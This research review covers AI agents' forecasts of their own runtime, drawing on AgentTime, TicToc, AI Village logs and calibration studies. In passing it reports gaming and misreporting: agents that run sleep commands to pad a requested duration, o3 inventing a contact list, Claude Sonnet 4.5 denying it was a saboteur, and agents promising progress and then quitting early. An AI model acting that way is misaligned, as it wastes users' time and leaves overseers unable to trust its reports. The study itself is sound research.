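| Clock tool | The finished session | The usual ones, plus one that returns the elapsed time |
| Finished session | The finished session | The usual ones |
| No tools | The finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the log, including the model's reasoning | None |
| Stripped | The same transcript without time cues or reasoning | None |

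With the clock tool, the answers were almost exact. Removing the clock tool, then all tools, then the original session made little difference. Only removing the time cues raised the error sharply. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and those of Astra and Fable 5.1 reached about 2.6. Fable 5.1's error was 1.9 times what it had been with the cues, which implies an earlier factor of about 1.4.

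Many agents had searched their own transcripts for clock readings, so their good answers probably came from subtracting one timestamp from another. When given transcripts without timestamps, Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers until the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Sol always gave a number, but its errors were the largest.

Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from the exam questions. Without those, estimates on stripped transcripts were typically off by a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable 5.1. Sol must have been off by a factor of more than 20 on the exam questions for its overall factor to reach 5.38.

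An error that large may be due more to the test than to Sol. Reasoning is nearly all of the work on an exam question, so a transcript without it contains little evidence of how long the work took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also describe these questions in one place as padded to a requested time, though they say in their account of the method that the runs had no requested duration. If the agents did spend time waiting, a transcript without timestamps would not show it. A sixth condition, with the reasoning kept and only the time cues removed, would show how much the missing reasoning and any hidden waiting each contributed to the error.

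### Recall with no time cues at all

Garikaparthi ran an earlier recall test in which the models never saw a timestamp. Right after a model finished a task, Garikaparthi showed it the task and its response and asked how many seconds the response had taken. GPT-4o answered 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 answered 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. GPT-5's answers were about 1.7 times the actual time, much closer than its forecasts, which were about 6 times the actual time. GPT-4o's answers were about 5.2 times the actual time, which was less accurate than its forecasts.

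OLMo3-7B came close, with a median ratio of 0.94. Garikaparthi considers this a coincidence because the model's estimates had a correlation of −0.06 with its runtimes. But the same correlation is reported for the model's forecasts, so it may not describe the recall answers.

On the six tasks with tools, GPT-5's recall of how long it had taken was erratic. It put a 67-second refactoring job at about half an hour and a 75-second programming job at about 30 seconds. Its recalled times were typically off by a factor of about 7, compared with about 9 for its forecasts of the same tasks. But the forecasts were all too long, so dividing them by a constant could correct most of the error, whereas the recalled times ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the real ones.

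GPT-4o's estimates after the fact were about 30 seconds or less for the four runs that had apparently hit a ten-minute limit. These estimates can be scored, unlike its forecasts for the same runs, because the elapsed time is known regardless of what ended the run.

### Transcript length as a substitute for a clock

A model without timestamps can still see how much text a run produced. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko counted the visible events in each transcript. On a log scale, the count had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. When the agents reported their own runtimes after the runs, the correlations were slightly lower, at 0.86 and 0.48.

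The weaker correlation in Codex may partly reflect how little the runtimes varied, as with Sol's runs on ProgramBench.

The agents' reports might still contain information about elapsed time that the number of events does not. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko claimed that they do in an earlier account of their work, but dropped the claim in their October 2026 paper and wrote that the correlations can't settle the question. A better test would compare runs with the same number of events. If agents reported longer times for the runs that had taken longer, they would have to be using evidence other than the number of events.

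To convert length into minutes, a model also needs to know its own speed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that models can convert token counts into clock time. They found that models had some ability to do this, which varied with size and reasoning ability.

### Whether agents act on timestamps

The agents in AgentTime used timestamps well when someone asked them about time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take time into account when nobody mentions it. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already looked something up and the user then asks a question that depends on that information. For example, an agent can reuse a share price it fetched three seconds ago, but should check again if three hours have passed.

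Each conversation came in three versions with different time gaps before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. They scored each model separately on the cases where people wanted a new call and the cases where they did not, then averaged the two percentages. A model that always called the tool or guessed would score 50%.

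Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65%. Cheng and colleagues also stated the elapsed time directly (e.g. "2 minutes passed"), in case the models had trouble subtracting timestamps. This didn't improve most models' scores, and the rest gained at most four percentage points.

When given timestamps, most models called tools more often, even when people thought a new call was unnecessary. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. The models seem to have treated the number of turns as a sign of how old the information was. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

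Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini but did little for most others.

All of these models are older than the ones in AgentTime, and newer ones may do better. The tasks differ too, since TicToc is about how old information is, not how long the agent's own work takes. But the results suggest that an agent could have the timestamps it needs to notice a task is running late and still not use them until someone asks.

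A negotiation experiment in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had a similar result. Pairs of agents bargained over a job offer. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was four to six minutes of simulated speech, they often did much better if they were told the remaining time at every turn than if they were told the limit only at the start.

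### Working for a requested time

To test whether agents can control how long they work, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to all 222 AgentTime tasks. They asked the agent to "work on this task for a full" 20 minutes, or another set period, and to complete it as well as it could in that time. Each agent attempted every task three times, each in a new session. The three requested times typically differed by factors of four, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest request was 60 hours. The researchers excluded seven runs that Fable 5.1 refused, leaving 1,991.

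| | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 39% | 63% | 4% |
| Ended earlier | 13% | 3% | 55% |
| Ended later | 48% | 34% | 41% |
| Typical factor | 1.77 | 1.18 | 2.86 |
| Increase in runtime for a request 16 times longer | 5.0 times | 12.1 times | 1.9 times |

The 5% margin is strict for short requests. An agent asked to work for 75 seconds must stop within four seconds of that, and a single step can take longer than four seconds. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns, and 167 of its 226 late runs were for the shortest time requested on a task. A user who asks for "a full" hour may also mind an early finish more than a late one. 97% of Astra's runs, 87% of Sol's and 45% of Fable 5.1's lasted at least 95% of the requested time.

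Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over the requested time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Its median run on the longest requests lasted 0.3 times the requested time. The requested time made much more difference on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation task, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

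These results reflect the agent's willingness to work to a set time as well as its ability to do so. The two parts of the instruction conflict when an agent finishes early or can't finish in time, and Fable 5.1 may have prioritised completing the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested only one wording, so nobody knows whether a firmer request would have changed its behaviour.

Training probably matters too. *Timely Machine* (2026) describes a small model, TimelyLM-8B, trained to reason within time budgets. When the researchers cut the budgets by a quarter, the model checked a timer, adjusted its reasoning, and finished more tasks on time than models without this training, such as Qwen3-8B. However, a deadline is easier to meet than a requested duration, because an agent can meet a deadline by finishing early.

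### Swapping the harnesses

Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code and the other two agents ran in Codex, so the harness could have caused part of the gap. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. For each combination of model and harness, they calculated a slope similar to the compression exponent, but this one measures how runtime changes with the requested time on the same task. The ideal slope is again 1.

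| | Ended within 5% of the request | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in Codex | 61% | 0.92 |
| Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 0.78 |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 0.23 |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 0.07 |

Changing the model moved the slope by about 0.7, while changing the harness moved it by about 0.15. Astra still followed requests far more closely than Fable 5.1 when each ran in the other's harness.

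Astra's on-time share fell sharply in Claude Code, but all of its misses there were overruns, including every run at a task's shortest requested time. Its steps there took a median of 25 seconds, which makes a 75-second request hard to hit. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may explain some of the drop. When Astra repeated 20 question runs through that provider in its usual harness, seven were on time, compared with 12 originally.

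Codex's optional reminders of the current time could also have helped Astra. Codex gained them in June 2026, according to *Time-Aware Agents* (2026), but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not report whether their runs used them. The reminders can't explain most of Astra's lead, because Sol ran in Codex too and Astra kept much of its advantage in Claude Code.

Fable 5.1 could also read a clock, but it tended to check it late. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time. It then planned its pace as if the 75 seconds had just begun, and answered after 15 minutes.

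### What agents did with the time

An agent can finish on time without working for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs, except those on the exam questions. They counted a run as working to the end if its result changed in the last fifth of the time or a necessary job was still running.

All four of Fable 5.1's on-time runs met this standard, but only 11 of Astra's 49 did. In 24 of the others, Astra re-checked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol ran a sleep command in 3 of its 13 on-time runs. These samples are small and come mostly from three benchmarks. Re-checking can be useful, whereas sleeping clearly wasted time. Fable 5.1 wasted time in another way on an exam question, where it had its answer after about 20 seconds but kept calling the clock until the requested 75 seconds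 had passed.

Extra time usually did not improve the result. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Compared with the shortest, the longest produced the same score for 62–64% of tasks, a higher score for 23–25%, and a lower score for roughly one in eight. A longer run should rarely make the work worse, so most of the lower scores were probably due to chance, in which case chance must also explain some of the higher ones.

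Many tasks also left little room for extra time to improve scores. Astra answered 96% of the GPQA runs correctly across all three durations. But stopping early lowered scores when an agent did need the time. On one desktop task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

### Why keeping to a time is easier than forecasting one

Astra typically kept within a factor of 1.18 of a requested time, but its forecasts for the same 222 tasks were off by a factor of 2.9. An agent can keep to a requested time by checking the clock and deciding when to stop, even if it doesn't know how much work the task involves. To forecast how long the task will take, it has to estimate that work before starting.

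The two abilities did not go together in the other agents either. Fable 5.1 made the most accurate forecasts of the three but was the worst at keeping to a requested time, behind even Sol, which made the least accurate forecasts.

Astra's control over its runtime could nevertheless hide its forecasting errors. Suppose it forecasts 30 minutes for a job it would normally finish in ten. If it treated its forecast as a request to work for 30 minutes, it could spend the other 20 minutes re-checking its work or sleeping. Its forecast would then look almost perfect, even though the user had waited three times as long as necessary.

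## Records and reports from agents in use

Agents now do a great deal of work outside experiments, but there is little evidence on how well they forecast how long that work will take. The main sources are a brief analysis of logs from one long-running group of agents, Anthropic's check of its model's estimates of how long tasks take humans, and stories from users of coding agents.

### Time estimates in the AI Village

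In the AI Village, a project the non-profit AI Digest has run since 2 April 2025, agents built on different companies' models pursue open-ended goals together, such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, and all share a group chat. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that after every 40 actions an agent is prompted to write down what it wants to remember, and it then starts a new session with those notes. It may therefore remember finishing a job but not when it started the job.

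In August 2026, before publishing AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko briefly described their findings from the Village's logs. When timestamps were present, agents correctly stated how long they had been working. The researchers also examined 6,070 pauses in which agents had chosen to stay idle, and report that the gap between estimated and actual time "more than doubles in geometric mean". This could mean that the estimates were typically off by more than a factor of two, or that the error was more than twice as large as with timestamps. The researchers don't say whether the estimates were too high or too low, or whether agents made them before or after the pause.

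The result fits the experiments in which removing time cues made agents much worse at judging elapsed time. An idle agent also produces little text, so it can't estimate elapsed time from the length of its transcript. But a pause involves no work, so these errors don't show how well agents forecast how long tasks will take.

The 6,070 pauses are also less informative than that many independent ones would be. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* lists 31 agents, and pauses by the same agent are likely to have similar errors. If the pauses were spread evenly over those agents, and errors by the same agent had a correlation of only 0.1, the sample would be about as informative as 300 independent pauses.

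### Agents that copy one another's estimates

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found that agents in the Village copied one another's time estimates. After an agent saw another's estimate, its own next estimate was within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched controls. In one case, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 minutes had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

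Two agents that read the same clock would also agree without copying each other. The controls rule this out only if the control agents were just as likely to be working together and to have a clock, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't explain how they matched the controls. An experiment could settle the question by showing agents a randomly chosen figure from a peer.

The Village's own accounts describe agents copying other claims in a similar way. In its review of 2025, AI Village reports that OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents also came to believe in the list, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied it. Another agent produced the timestamped logs,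 but the group still began to doubt the logs.

If agents copy estimates, agreement between them is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Averaging three estimates reduces the typical error by about 42% if their errors are independent, but by only about 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

Runtimes can spread between agents in the same way. Kozobarich reports that once one agent announced it was wrapping up for the day, others did the same. Two agents could both forecast an hour and stop after an hour because one was following the other, and their forecasts would look accurate.

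AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists no posts about the Village with titles about time estimates. AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the data, so other researchers could check these findings.

### Anthropic's check of estimates of human time

Anthropic has compared its model's time estimates with recorded times on a much larger set of real tasks, but human developers did those tasks. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how much time people save by using it. For each of 100,000 conversations, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent with Claude. The estimates without AI averaged about 90 minutes, and the estimated time saving was about 80%.

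Anthropic tested the first kind of estimate on tickets from JIRA, a program in which software teams record their tasks. The tickets came from open-source projects and included the developers' own estimates and the time they later logged. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the title and description of each of 1,000 tasks.

| Estimates by | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logs |
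|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tasks with their actual times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly less informative than the developers'. The rank correlations support this, but on a log scale, the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in actual time and Claude's for about 21%.

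The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. They may also have adjusted their work to fit their estimates, as people do in other software projects, which would make the estimates look more accurate. Claude may have seen some of these public tickets during training.

Claude's estimates were much more compressed than the developers', too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. They were also too high overall. Claude was consistent across different wordings of the question, though this doesn't rule out systematic error. When Anthropic reworded the question for 1,800 conversations, the estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a log scale.

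None of this measures how well Claude forecasts its own runtime. The check is relevant to agents only if they base their forecasts on how long people take. Claude also estimated how many minutes the user spent in the conversation. That estimate is closer to a runtime, but it includes the user's reading and typing, and Anthropic did not check it against recorded times.

Later records of this kind are larger but have the same limitation. Anthropic now has Claude rate a sample of conversations on several measures, including how complex the task was and whether it succeeded. The Decoder reports that the sample contains two million conversations and transcripts, and that "complexity" means the time a person would need without AI. Claude gives these ratings after the work, so they are not forecasts.

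### Weeks quoted for an hour's work

Users of coding agents often report that an agent estimates days or weeks for work it then finishes within the hour. *It'll Take About 2-3 Weeks*, a humorous sketch by Alex @ Vibe Agent Making, describes asking an agent how long it would take to build a small piece of a web service with a test. The agent said two to three weeks, finished in 43 minutes, and then wrote that the work "took longer than expected". In May 2026, Clinton Stark reported that Claude had estimated 6–8 hours of coding for a job that took about ten minutes. In August, Eivind Kjosbakken described a chatbot feature that took a day after Claude had estimated three to four weeks.

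The estimate in Stark's example was 36 to 48 times too high. The agent's forecast in the sketch was about 110 to 170 times too high if a week means 40 working hours, and about 470 to 700 times too high if it means a calendar week.

These errors are far larger than the average overestimates of 1.3 to 3 times that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured in AgentTime. One likely reason is that some of the agents were estimating how long a human team would take. Another is that people remember and repeat the most striking misses. If errors follow a normal distribution on a log scale, AgentTime's results imply that GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast would be at least 40 times too long on about one task in 65, and Fable 5.1's on about one in 600. Because many people use agents every day, even such rare misses would produce many reports.

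Some users also say that inflated forecasts change what agents do. An agent might stop to ask permission before a "1–2 week" phase that would take minutes, or patch a fault rather than repair it properly because it expects the repair to take too long. If so, records of completed work would leave out some of the worst overestimates, because nobody would learn how long the abandoned work would have taken. The records would then make agents' forecasts look better than they are, which is the opposite of the bias in users' anecdotes.

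### Estimating in rounds of tool calls

One practical response is to have the agent estimate its work in steps and convert them to minutes at the end. ZhangHanDong, in *agent-estimation*, a set of instructions that users can install in a coding agent, defines a round as one cycle of thinking, writing code, running it, reading the result and deciding whether to fix something. The agent then follows five steps:

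1. It splits the task into modules that it could build and test separately.
2. It estimates the rounds for each module, from 1–2 for familiar code to 8–15 for highly uncertain work.
3. It multiplies each estimate by a risk factor between 1 and 2.
4. It adds 10–20% of the original total for joining the modules together.
5. It multiplies the number of rounds by the minutes per round, normally 3.

Suppose a task has three modules.

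| Module | Rounds | Risk factor | Adjusted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Data processing | 4 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Connection to an unfamiliar service | 8 | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| Joining the modules (15% of 14) | | | 2.1 |
| Total | | | 21.3 |

At 3 minutes per round, the forecast is 64 minutes. Those 3 minutes include the user's time reviewing the work, so the forecast covers more than the agent's runtime.

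ZhangHanDong gives no figures on how accurate these forecasts are. The method could overestimate, because the risk factors can only raise an estimate. Every module also needs at least one round, so splitting a simple job into many modules makes the forecast longer. The method could also underestimate, because the agent may forecast too few rounds, just as agents underestimate how many tokens they will use.

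The main advantage is that a user can check the number of rounds and the time per round separately. If the job above took 30 rounds of 0.8 minutes each, it lasted 24 minutes, and the forecast was about 2.7 times the actual duration. The forecast number of rounds was 0.71 times the actual number, and the assumed time per round was 3.75 times the actual time. The user could then correct the time per round using a few timed runs.

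### What records can add to experiments

Records from ordinary use cover situations that experiments usually leave out. In the Village, goals in 2025 lasted between 20 and 80 hours, and agents had to rely on notes from earlier sessions. Kozobarich describes an agent that repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. Automatic reminders got it working again. A forecast for such an agent depends as much on what makes it stop as on the amount of work.

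Real tasks can also change after the forecast. In another of Kozobarich's examples, agents discussing a scavenger hunt for people turned it within five minutes into a worldwide project with buried time capsules and sensor data. Even an accurate forecast for the original hunt would have been a poor guide to the new project. Experiments with fixed tasks can't show how often this happens.

But records rarely allow a fair comparison of forecast and outcome, because few contain a forecast made before the work began. A researcher could search the agents' messages for phrases such as "this will take an hour", but agents may volunteer forecasts mainly for large or unusual jobs. AI Village calls its findings "existence proofs", which show that something can happen but not how often. The Village also has only one continuing instance of most models, so an agent's habit may come from its memories rather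 than from the model.

Records are also incomplete when users interrupt or redirect an agent. If a user stops a run after ten minutes, the record shows only that the full job would have taken longer than that. Leaving out interrupted runs would make the average run time too short and forecasts look too high, because long runs have more time to be interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 2% each minute, about 82% of ten-minute runs will finish undisturbed, but only 30% of one-hour runs will. Records of human projects have a similar gap when companies cancel projects before they finish.

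### What a useful log would contain

A log could avoid many of these problems if it recorded the following for every task, including those that never started.

| Field | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| The forecast, the exact question and the time of the answer | To confirm that the agent forecast its own runtime before starting |
| The task and any later changes to it | To compare the forecast with the same job |
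| Model, harness, reasoning setting and speed setting | To avoid mixing agents that work at different speeds |
| Start and stop times from a clock the agent can't change | To avoid relying on the agent's own account |
| Time spent waiting for users or other agents | To separate delays from the agent's work |
| Clocks and other agents' estimates that the agent could see | To detect copying |
| Why the run stopped, or why it never started | To identify interrupted, failed and declined tasks |
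| An independent check of the result | To separate quick successes from quick failures |

The AI Village dataset has some of the data needed to study agents' time forecasts, including timestamps, the goals of about 37,000 computer sessions and a dated list of changes to the agents' instructions and tools. It comes with a warning that agents sometimes misreport what happened, so researchers should check their accounts against the screenshots. AI Digest doesn't mention forecasts in its description of the tables. Researchers could fill this gap, the largest one, by asking each agent for a forecast before a session, but they would still need to know why each session ended.

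## Attempts to improve agents' forecasts

Many of the methods that improve people's forecasts do so by making their estimates longer. Agents, however, usually forecast too many minutes, too few tokens and too high a chance of success. A method that improves one of these forecasts may make another worse.

Researchers have tried some of the human methods on agents, often in an altered form.

| Method used with people | Closest trial on agents | How close it comes |
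|---|---|---|
| Studying the task first | Reading the documentation and trying the program before forecasting minutes | Direct test |
| Correcting forecasts for past bias | Rescaling stated probabilities of success | Direct test |
| Learning from past results | A series of paid tasks with known results | Partial: success, not time |
| Imagining failure | Searching finished work for bugs | Partial: after the work, not before |
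| Combining estimates | Merging forecasts made before and after the work | Partial: one model made both |
| Ranges built from past errors | Training a model to give ranges | Partial: training replaces the calculation |
| Estimating each part separately | Forecasting tokens for each stage of the work | Partial: no comparison with a single total |
| Backward planning, asking about an ideal case first | None in these experiments | Untested |

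### More information about the task

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents forecast their runtime better when they know more about the task. On ProgramBench, they asked Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for forecasts under three conditions, three times each. In the first, the agent saw only the task description. In the second, it also had any existing documentation. In the third, it could also run the program in a sandbox before answering.

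Neither model's error fell consistently with more evidence. Sol already tended to overestimate, and its forecasts became longer as it learned more, which tended to make the overestimates larger. Each feature in the manual was one more thing to allow time for, much as people forecast longer times when they list the parts of a task.

Sol had little chance to improve its forecasts, because its runs usually stopped after about thirty minutes regardless of the program. Opus 5's runtime varied more with the task, so its lack of consistent improvement is stronger evidence that extra study doesn't help.

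### Learning from past results

People forecast better when they receive measured times from earlier tasks. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their own success better after seeing their earlier results. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python task. If the model accepted, it earned $1 for working code and lost $1 for code that failed. It stated its chance of success before each decision, and could still see the earlier contracts, its code and the results. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences and chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve.

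If a model accepts a share *a* of the tasks it can solve and a share *b* of those it can't, its average profit per contract in dollars is

(a − b)/2

Accepting everything or declining everything earns nothing on average, and perfect choices earn 50 cents.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model remained overconfident, forecasting an average chance of success above 50% after failing about half the time. AUROC rose only slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones.

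A model can earn more by raising the confidence it requires to accept a task, even if it gets no better at distinguishing tasks it can solve from those it can't. Suppose its confidence is normally distributed within each group, with equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.71. If it accepts 95% of the tasks it can solve, it also accepts 81% of those it can't, and earns 7 cents per contract. With a higher threshold, it accepts 65% of the tasks it can solve and 35% of those it can't, and earns 15 cents. The more profitable models seem to have improved mainly in this way.

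Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. The past failures may also have affected its choices more than its stated probabilities. If so, a user who read only the probabilities would miss much of what it had learned.

The models also had few results to learn from. A model facing its ninth contract had seen at most eight, and a success rate calculated from eight results is typically off by about 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. The more cautious models saw even fewer, because declined contracts produced no result. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning turned off.

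An older study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), gave 20 models management decisions to test them for 30 biases known from people. For the planning fallacy, it tested whether a model would revise a time plan after being told of past overruns. This bias was among the weakest of the 30 on average. The result is mainly of historical interest because the models were of the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they were planning other people's projects rather than forecasting their own work.

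Anchoring was much stronger. In one example, a model chose what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a service. In a second version, the model first had to say whether it intended to allocate more than 87%. The average anchoring score was 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect, and 19 of the 20 models scored above zero.

Anchoring complicates any attempt to help an agent by showing it past runtimes. If the agent's forecasts move towards the numbers it sees, it may have learned from them or may only be copying them. A useful check is whether the forecasts get better at separating long tasks from short ones. In Bai and colleagues' token experiment, a worked example raised both the forecasts and their correlations with actual token use. The example was the same for every task, so copying alone would have raised the forecasts without improving the correlations.

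Examples don't always help, though. Anthropic's ten software tickets with measured times did not consistently improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of human time.

### Searching for failure

Kaddour and colleagues tried a method similar to imagining failure in advance, but applied it after the work was done. They told the reviewing agent to look for problems in a finished fix, such as unusual cases it didn't handle, before estimating whether the fix was correct.

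In one task, the fix added a missing identifier to a search in Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance.

The table compares ordinary review with bug-finding for each model. The last two columns show how many percentage points the estimates fell for fixes that worked and for fixes that failed.

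| Model | Average estimate | Brier score | AUROC | Fall for working fixes | Fall for failed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% → 61% | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% → 62% | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% → 47% | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 | 16 |

All the Brier scores improved, but an overconfident forecaster can improve its score by lowering every estimate by the same amount. The last two columns test for this. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for good and bad fixes, so the prompt made it more pessimistic but little better at telling good fixes from bad ones. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad fixes, which suggests they found real faults. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5).

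Even after the improvement, no model beat 0.25, the score it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Bug-finding also cost more, at $0.52 per review instead of $0.23.

The researchers also combined each model's estimates from before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two made GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 less overconfident than in their ordinary reviews, but no better at separating good fixes from bad ones. Taking the higher gave these models their best AUROCs, 0.68 and 0.65, but made them more overconfident. Users might therefore prefer the higher estimate for ranking tasks and the lower one for a realistic probability.

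### Correcting forecasts with arithmetic

If an agent is always too confident, a user can correct its probabilities without changing the prompt. One standard method, Platt scaling, replaces each stated probability *p* with

q = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bp))

and chooses *a* and *b* so that the new values best match past results.

Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews calibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts much better than bug-finding did. Kaddour and colleagues measured expected calibration error by grouping forecasts by stated probability and averaging the gap between each group's forecasts and its success rate. Platt scaling reduced this error to 0.01, while bug-finding left it at 0.30.

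A constant forecast of 35%, this model's success rate, would have reached zero. Platt scaling can't improve on how well the original forecasts tell tasks apart. As long as *b* is positive, the correction keeps the tasks in the same order from lowest to highest forecast, so AUROC, which depends only on this order, doesn't change.

A user can still tell from the corrected forecasts that an agent fails too often to be worth using, but not which tasks it would succeed at.

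Dividing runtime forecasts by a known bias has the same limit, since it can't change which tasks look long. It also requires enough past runs to measure the bias. Let B be the true bias and σ the standard deviation of the errors on a log scale. An estimate of log B from n runs has a variance of σ²/n, so dividing by the estimated bias reduces the expected squared log error only if

n > σ²/(log B)²

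If the errors follow a normal distribution, the results in AgentTime imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 for both Sol and Fable 5.1. Sol's forecasts are about 3 times too long, so two timed runs are enough for the correction to help on average. Fable 5.1's forecasts are only 1.3 times too long, so it takes about 20 runs, and with fewer the correction makes the forecasts worse on average.

The bias can also change suddenly. A user might learn to divide Sol's forecasts by 3, then switch to OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, which generates text up to 14 times faster. If the agent spends nearly all its time generating text and its forecasts stay the same, the corrected forecasts could be up to 14 times too long.

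### Training models to forecast resources

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to forecast the tokens remaining in Sokoban puzzles. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

Before training, the model correctly judged whether a run could still succeed within its budget in 25.5% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised this to about 90%. Half the test cases were possible and half impossible, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The untrained model probably scored lower because many of its answers were in the wrong format, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it already had much of the ability to make these judgments. The prompt showed how many tokens the run had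 used, so a simple rule such as "impossible once most of the budget is gone" might have done fairly well.

Forecasting the remaining amount was harder. The share of forecast ranges that contained the true amount rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28%. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that precise forecasts need better reasoning.

The reward explains part of the low coverage. It was 1.8 times the score that Lin and colleagues used to test the untrained models, so a wider range was more likely to earn a reward but earned a smaller one. If the middle of the range has normally distributed errors with a median size of 28%, the range with the highest expected reward is about 47% as wide as the true amount and contains that amount only 43% of the time. Training with this reward therefore did little to encourage much higher coverage.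 When the researchers used examples with ranges extending 1,000 tokens to either side, coverage rose above 90%, but the middle of the range was typically off by 170%.

Results varied widely between tasks. After the same model was trained on each task separately, its ranges contained the true amount 57% of the time in Search-R1 and 79% of the time for costs in Warehouse. On SWE-bench, which is closest to everyday coding work, none of its ranges contained the true amount, and only about half of its answers had the right format.

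The skill also transferred poorly. Models trained on one task kept only 17–36% of their reward when forecasting another. In two of the three transfers, none of their predicted ranges contained the true amount, so the remaining reward came entirely from correctly answering "impossible".

Skipping the supervised stage made training fail. The model either called every case impossible or produced answers in an invalid format.

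### Rewarding confidence by the final outcome

Hathidara trained the same small model to forecast success. The model stated its confidence *c* with each action, and when the run ended, every step received a score based on the final outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The model can't change the middle term, so it gets the highest average score by setting *c* equal to *p*. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. When the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.79 on average and a forecast of 80% scores 0.54.

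In live training, the model attempted each task six times. Training favoured steps from attempts that did better than the group's average, and steps whose confidence scored above average. The model could therefore learn to do the task while also learning to forecast its success.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs in three simulated environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. The table gives AUROCs, and the last column shows the trained model's after removing what the step number and output length could predict.

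| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and output length alone | Trained, with those two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
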